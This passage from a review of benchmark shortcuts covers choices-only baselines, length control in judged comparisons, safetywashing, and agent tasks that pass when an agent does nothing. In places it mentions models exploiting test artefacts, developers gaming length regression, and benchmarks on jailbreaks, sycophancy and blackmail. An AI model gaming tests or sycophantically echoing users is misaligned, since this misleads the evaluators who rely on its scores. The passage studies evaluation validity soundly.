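Information about regulation could also be outside the model's attention weights. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, searched Geneformer's activations with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second neural network that breaks the activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the features corresponded to known biological processes, such as cell division.

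Of 100 knockdowns, 92 changed at least one feature. But among 48 transcription factors, only three changed features that matched their known targets. After Kendiukhov retrained the autoencoder on cells from more tissues, five did, but none of the original three were among them, so some of these matches may be due to chance. The test may also have missed real matches, because it used only 20 cells per knockdown, an average knockdown changed only 2.5 features, and TRRUST, the database of known targets, is incomplete.

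A model can still be useful even if its attention maps are poor guides to gene regulation. In an interview in *Current opinions on large cellular models*, one of Geneformer's developers described finding a new transcription factor in heart muscle cells by simulating changes to genes. Experiments then confirmed that the cells needed it to contract with normal force.

Residualisation can also be too weak. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network to recognise breast cancer from gene expression, then scored each protein by how much its neighbourhood contributed to the predictions. To check for a degree shortcut, they linearly regressed the scores on the logarithm of degree and ranked the proteins again by the residuals. With their untuned score, of the well-known cancer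 genes TP53 and MYC, TP53 stayed in 5th place and MYC fell from 151st to 869th.

TP53's stability is weak evidence that its score did not depend on degree. TP53 and MYC each have about 2,000 neighbours, and the fitted line subtracts roughly 21 points from each. That is about 2% of TP53's score of 983, but about three quarters of MYC's score of 27.6.

The straight-line fit to degree explained just 2.3% of the variation in the scores, which Higgins and colleagues take as a sign that degree had little influence. But a few extreme scores, such as TP53's, can dominate that percentage. The rank correlation between score and degree, which extreme values do not distort, was 0.69. A straight-line correction can leave much of such a relationship in place, and the team recommends degree-matched controls before drawing conclusions about mechanisms.

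## Multiple-choice questions answered without the question

A degree-only baseline tests for a shortcut the researcher already suspects. Shortcuts in written tests are harder to predict, so language-model researchers usually run a partial-input baseline, which in a multiple-choice test means giving a model the options without the question. With four options per question, random guessing scores 25% on average. If the model reliably scores higher, the options contain clues to the answer, or the model has memorized the test.

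Here is an invented item with its question removed:

- A. 12 metres
- B. 12 kilometres
- C. 14 kilometres
- D. 12 kilograms

People often write wrong options by altering the right one, so the right one has the most in common with the rest. In one four-option question, the answer is B, which shares its number with A and D and its unit with C, making three matches. A and D have two matches each, and C has one.

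The missing question was how deep the Kola borehole in Russia is. A model with broad knowledge might have inferred the question, since 12 kilometres is a famous depth for a borehole. It would then have used knowledge that the question was meant to test, whereas counting matches requires no such knowledge. The baseline's score does not distinguish between these two methods.

### From hypotheses to options

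In 2018 two teams used this method on natural language inference, the task of judging whether a premise makes a hypothesis true, false or neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier got 67% right on SNLI, a large dataset for this task, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The cues came from the paid workers who wrote the hypotheses, who often made a sentence false by using words like "nobody" and "no", or "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity.

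*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested models that saw only the hypothesis, without the premise, on ten datasets. On six, they were more accurate than always guessing the most common label. On one dataset, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, while the best published result for a model given both sentences was 80.6%.

Those baselines had to learn the cues from thousands of labelled examples. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, found that language models did not need such training. They prompted four models with the options and a few solved examples, and the models beat always choosing the most common answer in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The highest score was 58.5%, on the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag. To check for memorisation, the team also gave the models the question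 with four blank or four identical options, so that only a model that remembered the answer's letter could do well. The models did little or no better than they would have by always choosing the most common answer.

### A classifier trained on the options

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, combined the two approaches by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to pick the right answer from the options alone. If a benchmark had a training set, they trained the model on that. Otherwise, they trained it on a random half of the test set and measured its accuracy on the other half.

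| Benchmark | Subject | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | Common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | Plausible continuations of a text | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | A corrected subset of HellaSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level knowledge | 10% | 34% |
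| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images, with the images removed too | 10% | 51% |

On TruthfulQA, the six surface features that Namjoo and colleagues used had reached 68.9%, so the answers contain further cues that nobody had listed. Training also made a large difference. Without it, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues prompted it with the options alone. The figures in the table therefore measure how easily a classifier can learn to separate right options from wrong ones, and a model that has never seen the benchmark's answers would gain less from these cues.

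Wrong options written by a language model seem to make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to raise the number of options from four to ten, which should have made guessing harder, but the classifier scored slightly higher than on MMLU. The two benchmarks also differ in their questions, so the added options may not explain the higher score. However, the classifier also reached 61% on an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a model. In HellaSwag, people wrote the right endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so, as with HaluEval, a classifier only has to tell human writing from the model's.

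Other cues are more obvious. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands. Nine of the ten options are numbers with the unit J/K, and the correct one is 0 with no unit.

### Removing the options instead

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which a model sees the question without the options and answers in its own words. A second model then decides whether that answer means the same as a reference answer, without having to solve the problem itself.

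To compare ways of grading, the team used Scott's π, which measures how far two graders agree beyond chance:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the share of answers on which they agree and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. If each grader passes 70% of answers, Pₑ is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. Agreement on 90% of answers then gives a π of 0.76.

The team first used hard problems from MATH, a benchmark whose answers a program can check exactly. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with the program (π = 0.97). DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.98 when it matched answers to the reference but only 0.72 when it judged them without the reference. For multiple-choice results on the same problems, agreement with the program was only 0.26. In most of these disagreements, the model was right with options and wrong without them.

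Shortcuts only partly explain that low figure. A model can also guess, or test each option in turn, and earn credit for a problem it could not solve without seeing the options. In another variant, the model had to judge each option separately as true or false. Its overall accuracy was then about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but π was only 0.43 because the two methods disagreed about which problems the model had solved.

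For MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, two team members graded about 800 free answers per benchmark by hand. They kept only questions that had a single right answer and were specific enough to answer without options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. Recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, while multiple choice agreed with them much less. Some models also ranked differently under answer matching than under multiple choice. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when given options.

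Filtering reduced coverage by removing more than a third of the questions the team had graded, and MMLU-Pro lost many of its questions on law, history and psychology. The team also did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving vague answers or several answers at once.

### Missing passages and pictures

Many benchmarks pair a question with a passage or an image, which researchers can delete while keeping the question. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) includes such a test on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 96.3% correctly with the passage and 67.4% without it. Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller model, scored 89.5% with the passage and 53.4% without it.

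Image benchmarks have the same problem. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracies of 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which asks expert-level questions about images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four leading models on six image and video benchmarks, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Correct guesses count toward that figure. On a four-option test, a model that scored 50% with images and 25% by random guessing without them would keep half its accuracy.

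Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. The model had no access to any X-rays, but on held-out questions it beat every leading image model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The wording of the prompt affects such tests. When the team asked about a missing image as if it were there, models often described it in detail and answered confidently. GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that there was no image and that it should guess. Benchmark designers commonly use that kind of prompt to find questions that need no image, so they probably miss some.

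Some image benchmarks depend more on their images. On *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, removing the images cut Gemini 3 Flash's score from 45.2% to 20.4% and GPT-5 Mini's from 21.3% to 9.8%. Across the ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), the accuracy gained from the image ranged from about 1 to 77 percentage points.

A model may succeed without the image because it knows the subject or because the test has patterns, and these causes need different fixes. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish these causes by scoring a text-only model before and after training. They divide the test into five parts, train the model on the text of four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been scored. Any gain from training must come from patterns in the test itself.

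On VSI-Bench, which asks about spaces shown in videos, the score rose from 24.7 to 42.7. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". On MMMU the score barely changed, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Success on MMMU therefore seems to come mostly from knowledge models already have.

Brown and colleagues then removed the 54% of VSI-Bench questions whose answers were easiest to predict from such patterns. For a model trained on similar questions, the advantage of having the video grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4, so the increase depended on which questions they removed. On MMMU, removing the most predictable questions did no better than removing questions at random.

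### Models that can read the question

A model that can answer without the question doesn't necessarily rely on the same cues when it has the full input, as Srikanth and Rudinger had argued for natural language inference. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this for multiple choice with pairs of questions that have the same two options but different right answers. For example, "the sun" is right for one question and "the rain" for the other. A model that ignored the questions would choose the same option both times and score 50%.

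They found the pairs by treating 7,611 commonsense questions as nodes in a network and linking two questions if the right answer to each closely resembled a wrong option for the other. An algorithm then chose as many links as possible without using any question twice, which produced a set of 820 questions.

Twelve language models ranked in almost the same order on this set as on the original questions. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings where 1 means identical, was 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the prompt, so only three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of the models owed its rank mainly to shortcuts. The order would also have stayed much the same if all twelve had relied on shortcuts to a similar extent, so the result is better evidence for the rankings than for the scores.

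A model may also need real ability to succeed without the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a school science benchmark, from the options alone. The team read 180 pieces of reasoning by three other models. Some strategies were shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to infer the missing question. The inferred question matched the real one in 83% of cases where the model chose correctly and 9% of cases where it chose wrongly.

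Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and the team could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training. Still, a model that rejects an option because spiders do not eat grass is using school science, which is what ARC is supposed to test. The distinction between such reasoning and a shortcut also affects results. Using their toolkit BenchMarker, Balepur and colleagues found that models given the full question did much better on items they could also answer from the options alone. The models did slightly worse on items that the toolkit classed as containing actual shortcuts than on the rest.

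### Baselines that score near chance

A baseline may fail because the test is sound or because the baseline is too weak to find the shortcut. GoldenSwag is a version of HellaSwag that corrects its flaws, and models prompted with only the options did worse on it than on the original. But the classifier trained by Chandak and colleagues did better, scoring 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration, using 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian appeal-court judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried each question eight times, seeing only the options, with their order shuffled. It was right all eight times on 1,419 questions, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. Ovcharov removed every question that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times, which left 8,128. Haiku scored 20.4% on those,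 below the 25% expected by chance, so the remaining questions seemed free of shortcuts when tested with Haiku. But GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of them correctly without seeing the question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 49.3% correctly.

Some models scored above chance by favoring one answer position regardless of the options' content. Llama 3.1 8B chose option A 92% of the time, and A was right for 29% of the remaining questions. To correct for this, Ovcharov calculated the score each model would get from its position preferences alone, multiplying how often it chose each position by how often that position was right and adding the results. Llama's expected score was 28.7%, and its actual score was 29.2%. GPT-5.6 had almost no position preference, so its expected score was 25.0%, and it scored 26.5 points above that.

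The exam had been public since 2024, so the models might have memorised it. To test this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option from each question and asked the models to supply it, because nobody can work out from the law what wording an examiner made up. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, which suggests some exposure to the exam. But it was no more likely to answer those questions correctly from the options alone than it was the others.

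Knowledge of the law is a better explanation. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". A model that knows Ukraine's civil code can recognise the real legal phrase. Doing so shows some legal knowledge, but not the ability to apply the law to a question. Accuracy on the same test was at chance for LEXam, another law benchmark, whose options are phrases like "i and iii" that mean nothing without the statements in the question.

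Removing easy questions can create new shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every false hypothesis containing "no" would leave the word only in true and neutral ones, so a model could use it to rule out "false".

A shortcut may also be invisible in either half of the input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an artificial example by adding one code letter to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The pair of letters determines the label:

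| Premise letter | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis D | Hypothesis F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | neither | false |
| C | false | true | neither |
| E | neither | false | true |

Every row and column contains each label once, so one letter alone gives no information about the answer. A model therefore needs both halves of the input to use the code, but with both it can score 100% without understanding any of the text.

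Feng and colleagues found a milder version in SNLI. A classifier that read only the hypotheses scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, which removes 15% of the errors. For instance, the classifier correctly answered "false" for the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" when given the word "camera", probably because people in SNLI's photo captions tend to smile at cameras. A hypothesis-only baseline would miss this pattern, which a model given both sentences could use.

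### What two scores can establish

Suppose a model scores 80% with the question and a choices-only baseline scores 45%. It is tempting to conclude that the model solved 35% of the items properly and got the rest from shortcuts. The two scores do not imply this, because they leave open which items each one got right. These are the extreme cases:

| | Both right | Only the model | Only the baseline | Neither |
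|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest overlap | 45% | 35% | 0% | 20% |
| Smallest overlap | 25% | 55% | 20% | 0% |

So the model was right and the baseline wrong on between 35% and 55% of the items. In general, for a model score M and a baseline score B, that share is at least M − B (or zero, if B is larger) and at most the smaller of M and 1 − B. Rescaling the score by the baseline does not narrow this range.

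The range shrinks as the model's score with the question approaches 100%. On a sample of 400 of the judges' exam questions that remained after Ovcharov's filter, GPT-5.6 scored 95.7% with the question and 52.4% without it, so the share it could answer only with the question is between 43.3% and 47.6%.

Item-by-item results replace the range with an exact count, so evaluators should publish them. The count still depends on the baseline. If a better classifier raised the 45% in the example to 60%, the range would drop to between 20% and 40%, even though the model and the test had not changed. And when both get an item right, the baseline may have guessed luckily, or the model may have read the question and worked out the answer.

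## Answer length and general capability as confounds

Partial-input baselines can reveal shortcuts that nobody has identified, but answer length and general capability are already known to be likely confounds in two kinds of language-model score. A language model that judges which of two answers is better tends to choose the longer one, so researchers adjust the resulting scores for length. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so researchers measure how closely the two are correlated. One objection to both practices is that longer answers may really be better and more capable models may really be safer, so an adjustment could remove part of what the test should measure.

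### Judged comparisons

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions typical of what people ask a chatbot. The model under test and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities, and the baseline scores 50% against itself.

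Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested how much the win rate depends on length by changing only the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. The same change in prompt raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 9.2% to 24.4%.

AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first, because people in the data they had analysed showed a similar preference for longer answers. This became harder to defend once the benchmark was a public leaderboard, where a developer could raise a model's rank by making its answers longer.

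### Predicting the result at equal length

Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's recorded preferences. The probability that model m beats baseline b on instruction x is

P = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ],

where the logistic function turns any number into a probability. The terms stand for three influences on the judge:

- Model: θₘ − θ_b is the difference in overall strength.
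- Length: Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference counts for little more than a large one.
- Instruction: γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψₘ − ψ_b is how differently the two models respond to difficulty.

The team then sets Δ to zero, which removes the length term, and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions. The resulting length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would have preferred the evaluated model's answer if both answers had been equally long.

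Suppose a model has a strength difference of −0.4, the length coefficient φ is 1, and the difficulty term is left out. If the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76. The sum is 0.36, which gives a win rate of 59%. At equal length, the sum is −0.4 and the win rate is 40%, so the model is behind the baseline instead of ahead of it.

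On the real data, length control narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. An older version of GPT-4 with short answers rose 20 places on the leaderboard.

The team also compared the ranking with Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. With the correction, the rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the difference had a p-value of 0.07 and the uncorrected ranking already agreed closely with the votes.

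A simpler correction computes separate win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, then averages the two. It reached a correlation of 0.95, but it has the overlap problem described for link prediction. If a model nearly always writes more than the baseline, the shorter group contains few comparisons.

A developer could game the regression by cutting a model's losing answers to a few characters, because the regression would attribute those losses to length. This trick raised one win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure. Length control also does not fix the judge's other weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues showed that a fixed answer unrelated to the instructions could win most of the length-controlled comparisons.

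### What leaderboards correct for

Length confounds human votes too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a language model told to prefer longer answers would reproduce 57.1% of the votes in Chatbot Arena data.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, converts votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a logistic regression in which each model has a strength and the chance of winning depends on the difference between two strengths. In August 2024 LMSYS, which then ran the site, published a version with "style control" (LMSYS, 2024). As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, this version adds terms for length and for the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

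The length term is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by their total length. It is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word fragments) and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Length had the largest effect of the four features. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Arena still uses style control, according to its *FAQ*, and the list of corrections has grown. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a variant that also corrects for emoji and emotional tone. In May 2026, after the site began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced two more terms. One corrects for the advantage of appearing on the left, and the other for the advantage of coming from the same company as the model that wrote the chat's earlier replies.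 Scale AI's rival leaderboard corrected for length, formatting and loading time as of September 2025, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

Correcting for an answer's position on the screen is easier to justify than correcting for its formatting, because position has nothing to do with quality, while a list can make instructions easier to follow. Style also affected votes differently in web search than in ordinary chat, so in August 2025 Arena stopped applying style control by default on its web search leaderboard. In ordinary chat, the effects of style were fairly stable between April and July 2025, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*.

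Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational. For example, working through a reasoning problem step by step may make an answer both longer and better, and the regression's estimate of the effect of length would then include some of that improvement.

### When a tie is the wrong verdict

Suppose a judge gives model A's answers an average of 7 points out of 10 and model B's an average of 6, but A's answers average 400 words and B's average 200. Within each model's answers, every extra 100 words is associated with another 0.5 points. Controlling for length with a regression therefore subtracts 1 point for A's extra 200 words, which leaves the two models tied.

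Whether a tie is right depends on why longer answers score higher. B's real quality is 6 in every row of this table. The last two columns show what would happen if an editor cut A's answers to 200 words, removing the least useful parts first.

| Explanation | A's real quality | Correct verdict | Judge's score after the cut | Real quality after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding: the judge rewards length itself | 6 | Tie | 6 | 6 |
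| Detail: the extra words help the reader | 7 | A is better | 6 | 6 |
| Shared cause: knowing a subject well makes a model write both more and better | 7 | A is better | 7 | 7 |

The regression produces the same adjustment in all three cases because the scores and lengths it receives are the same. The adjustment is correct only when the judge rewards padding. If length improves quality, or if it merely accompanies quality and the judge ignores it, the adjustment removes a real advantage. Telling the cases apart requires an experiment that edits the answers and a measure of quality that does not come from the judge.

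The prompts that Dubois and colleagues used cannot separate padding from useful detail, since a model asked for more detail may supply both. *RATE* (2024) comes closer to the editor in the example. It used a language model to rewrite answers so that only one property, such as length, changed. Because rewriting can introduce other changes, the method rewrites the text a second time and compares the two rewritten versions. *RATE* tested reward models, which score answers during a language model's training, and found that their apparent preference for length may be mainly an artefact of comparing long answers with short ones without controlling for their other differences. This is evidence against the padding explanation, at least for those reward models.

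### Evidence for padding and for over-adjustment

Sometimes length is plainly an accident of how researchers collected the data. *When Benchmarks Mislead* describes a set of Urdu news articles in which the fake articles averaged 117 words and the real ones 35, because many of the real ones were brief agency reports. A classifier trained on this set labelled 99.7% of a second, balanced set as fake. Articles of both kinds in the second set averaged 160 to 170 words, so nearly all of them were as long as the fakes in the first. Correcting for length in this case would remove very little of what researchers wanted to measure.

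Judges can also reward detail that is wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied models that compare two answers about an image. The less informative answer was correct in 32% of the pairs, and judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the study balanced the pairs so that the less informative answer was correct in half of them, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge that scored 65% on the original pairs and 52% on the balanced ones would be right about 88% of the time when the more informative answer was correct, and 16% of the time when the less informative answer was correct.

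Comparing model judges with human raters can show how much of the judges' preference for longer responses people share. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, a measure of this preference was 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for people. If the human preference reflects real quality, only the difference of 4.4 points needs correcting. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) makes a similar comparison with a regression that uses response length to predict the gap between a judge's score and the average human score. In its simulated data, the gap grew by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. The simulation had a built-in length bias, so the result shows that the method can detect such a bias but not how large it is in practice. The method assumes that human raters do not reward padding.

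Training data provides the clearest evidence of over-adjustment. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments with two methods for making reward models less sensitive to length. Both reduced the correlation between length and reward, but the reward models then agreed less with human preferences overall. On prompts where people wanted the longer answer, their failure rate more than doubled. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also found signs of overcorrection in reward models trained to have no length bias. Even *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents a correction method, questions whether the right correlation between length and human preference is zero, since people often want thorough explanations.

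### A score for general capability

General capability raises the same problem on a larger scale. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether benchmarks that claim to measure safety mostly measure how capable a model is. If they do, a company can present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which the team calls safetywashing. Their method has four steps:

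1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects.
2. Rescale each benchmark's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most between models. This sum is the capability score.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with safety scored so that higher is safer.

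The capability score captured 70.8% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks, which follows almost directly from how strongly they correlate. If every pair of b benchmarks has correlation r, the first component captures (1 + (b − 1)r)/b of the variance. Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.675, which gives 70.2% for 12 benchmarks. Like the list of multifunctional genes, the score is a generic ranking that does well on many different tests.

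| Benchmark | What a high score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that a judge model rates highly | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that people vote for | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
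| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low and conclude that around half of safety benchmarks correlate strongly with capability. Scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics rose with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves often fell. The researchers warn against relying on that distinction without measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability.

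WMDP scores have a correlation of −0.88 with general capability, which is about as strong as a correlation of 0.89. Ranking models by WMDP therefore nearly reverses the capability ranking and adds little when comparing different models. *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* nonetheless considers WMDP safe from safetywashing, because more capable models get worse scores. WMDP is more informative when comparing a single model before and after training meant to remove hazardous knowledge.

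The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, averages the squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes. For a model's confidence in its chosen answer, it splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a),

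where c is the stated confidence and a is the accuracy at that confidence. Only the first part is about calibration. A model that always claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24. A model that claims 70% and is right 90% of the time is badly calibrated, yet its score is better, at 0.04 + 0.09, or 0.13.

Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with MMLU accuracy, compared with 0.201 for the square root of its calibration component alone. Ren and colleagues prefer a metric that leaves out accuracy from the start to one that needs adjusting later, because other researchers might forget to make the adjustment.

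### Choosing a model and crediting a method

A safety benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still be valid. A model that understands instructions better may really cause fewer accidents. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that a safety property that follows capability will probably improve as models grow, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere. They also note that capability makes some risks worse, including misuse for weapons.

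Whether to use the raw score or one adjusted for capability therefore depends on the decision. Suppose capability has a correlation of 0.8 with a benchmark and 0.7 with a record of real accidents avoided, and the benchmark and the record have a correlation of 0.56. The correlation left after adjusting for capability is proportional to 0.56 − 0.8 × 0.7, which is zero. A company choosing the safer of two models can still use the benchmark, because it predicts how well models avoid accidents. A team claiming that its new training method improved safety cannot rely on a higher benchmark score, because a more capable model would have produced the same gain.

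Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, applied such an adjustment to benchmarks for AI agents, with up to 22 models. They measured capability by two exams, MMLU and GPQA, and used residualisation, as Kendiukhov had for attention maps. For R-Judge, which asks models to recognise unsafe behaviour in records of agents, the correlation with capability depended on the metric. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe records, correlated with MMLU at 0.71. The share of safe records that a model correctly called safe correlated at only 0.16. This second correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models tested, so correlations from small groups of models are not very reliable.

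Capability correlated with success on a set of customer-service tasks (0.60). After adjustment for capability, none of the three safety benchmarks with enough data had a detectable association with success. But the analysis could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate one. Capability correlated negatively (−0.44) with scores on a test of whether models avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. *PropensityBench* (2025), another test of risky behaviour by agents, found almost no correlation between capability and safety (0.10).

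Not every association disappeared after adjustment. AgentHarm, which measures whether agents carry out harmful tasks, still had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). With only 19 models, the interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement supports AgentHarm as a measure of that behaviour, but not of safety in general.

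## Agent tasks passed by doing nothing

Some of the safety benchmarks in the previous section test AI agents, programs in which a language model acts through tools such as a web browser or a database. Agent benchmarks can contain tasks that a program passes by doing nothing, which is an especially simple shortcut. Researchers check for such tasks by running a trivial agent, which serves the same purpose as the degree-only baseline in link prediction.

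### How a program grades an agent

An agent can usually complete a task in several ways, so most benchmarks have a program check the result and ignore the steps. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the common methods. For coding tasks, the program runs tests on the agent's code. For tasks that ask for information, it compares the reply with a reference answer or searches the reply for certain words. For tasks that change something, such as a booking or a file, it compares the final state of the database or files with the expected state.

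τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer service, relies mainly on the last method. A language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop. The agent has the company's rules and a set of tools for reading and changing its database. As *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains, the agent succeeds only if the database ends up matching the expected outcome. Some tasks also require certain information in the agent's replies.

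Suppose a customer asks for a ticket change that the rules do not allow. The expected final database is then the same as the original. One agent looks up the ticket, checks the rules and politely refuses, while another sends an empty reply. Both pass because neither changes the database.

### Airline tasks and retail tasks

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 19 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks (38%), but only 6% of its retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues later found in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) that an empty run passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks (4.3%).

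The airline figure is much higher because far more of the airline tasks are impossible by design, like the forbidden ticket change. The small difference between the two retail figures probably comes from how each team counted. Zhu and colleagues counted intentionally unsolvable tasks, which make up about seven of the 115 retail tasks (6%). Zhang and colleagues counted only tasks that require neither a change to the database nor any particular information in the reply. An empty run passes about 15% of tasks across both sets, so quoting 38% for τ-bench as a whole is misleading.

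A trivial agent's score is a baseline for the benchmark, but real agents can score below it. HAL, the public leaderboard described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), tested a general-purpose agent on the 50 airline tasks in 14 versions, each with a different model or setting. Scores ranged from 10% to 54%, and at least seven were below the trivial agent's 38%. One reason is that an agent that acts can make changes it should not, and so fail tasks that doing nothing would pass.

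Even a score above the floor can be hard to interpret. An agent that passes all 19 no-change tasks and 8 of the other 31 scores 54%, and so does one that passes 4 of the no-change tasks and 23 of the others. The first may do little more than refuse, while the second can carry out most requests but often makes changes it should not. Reporting separate scores for the two groups of tasks would distinguish the two agents.

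### Full marks for an empty submission

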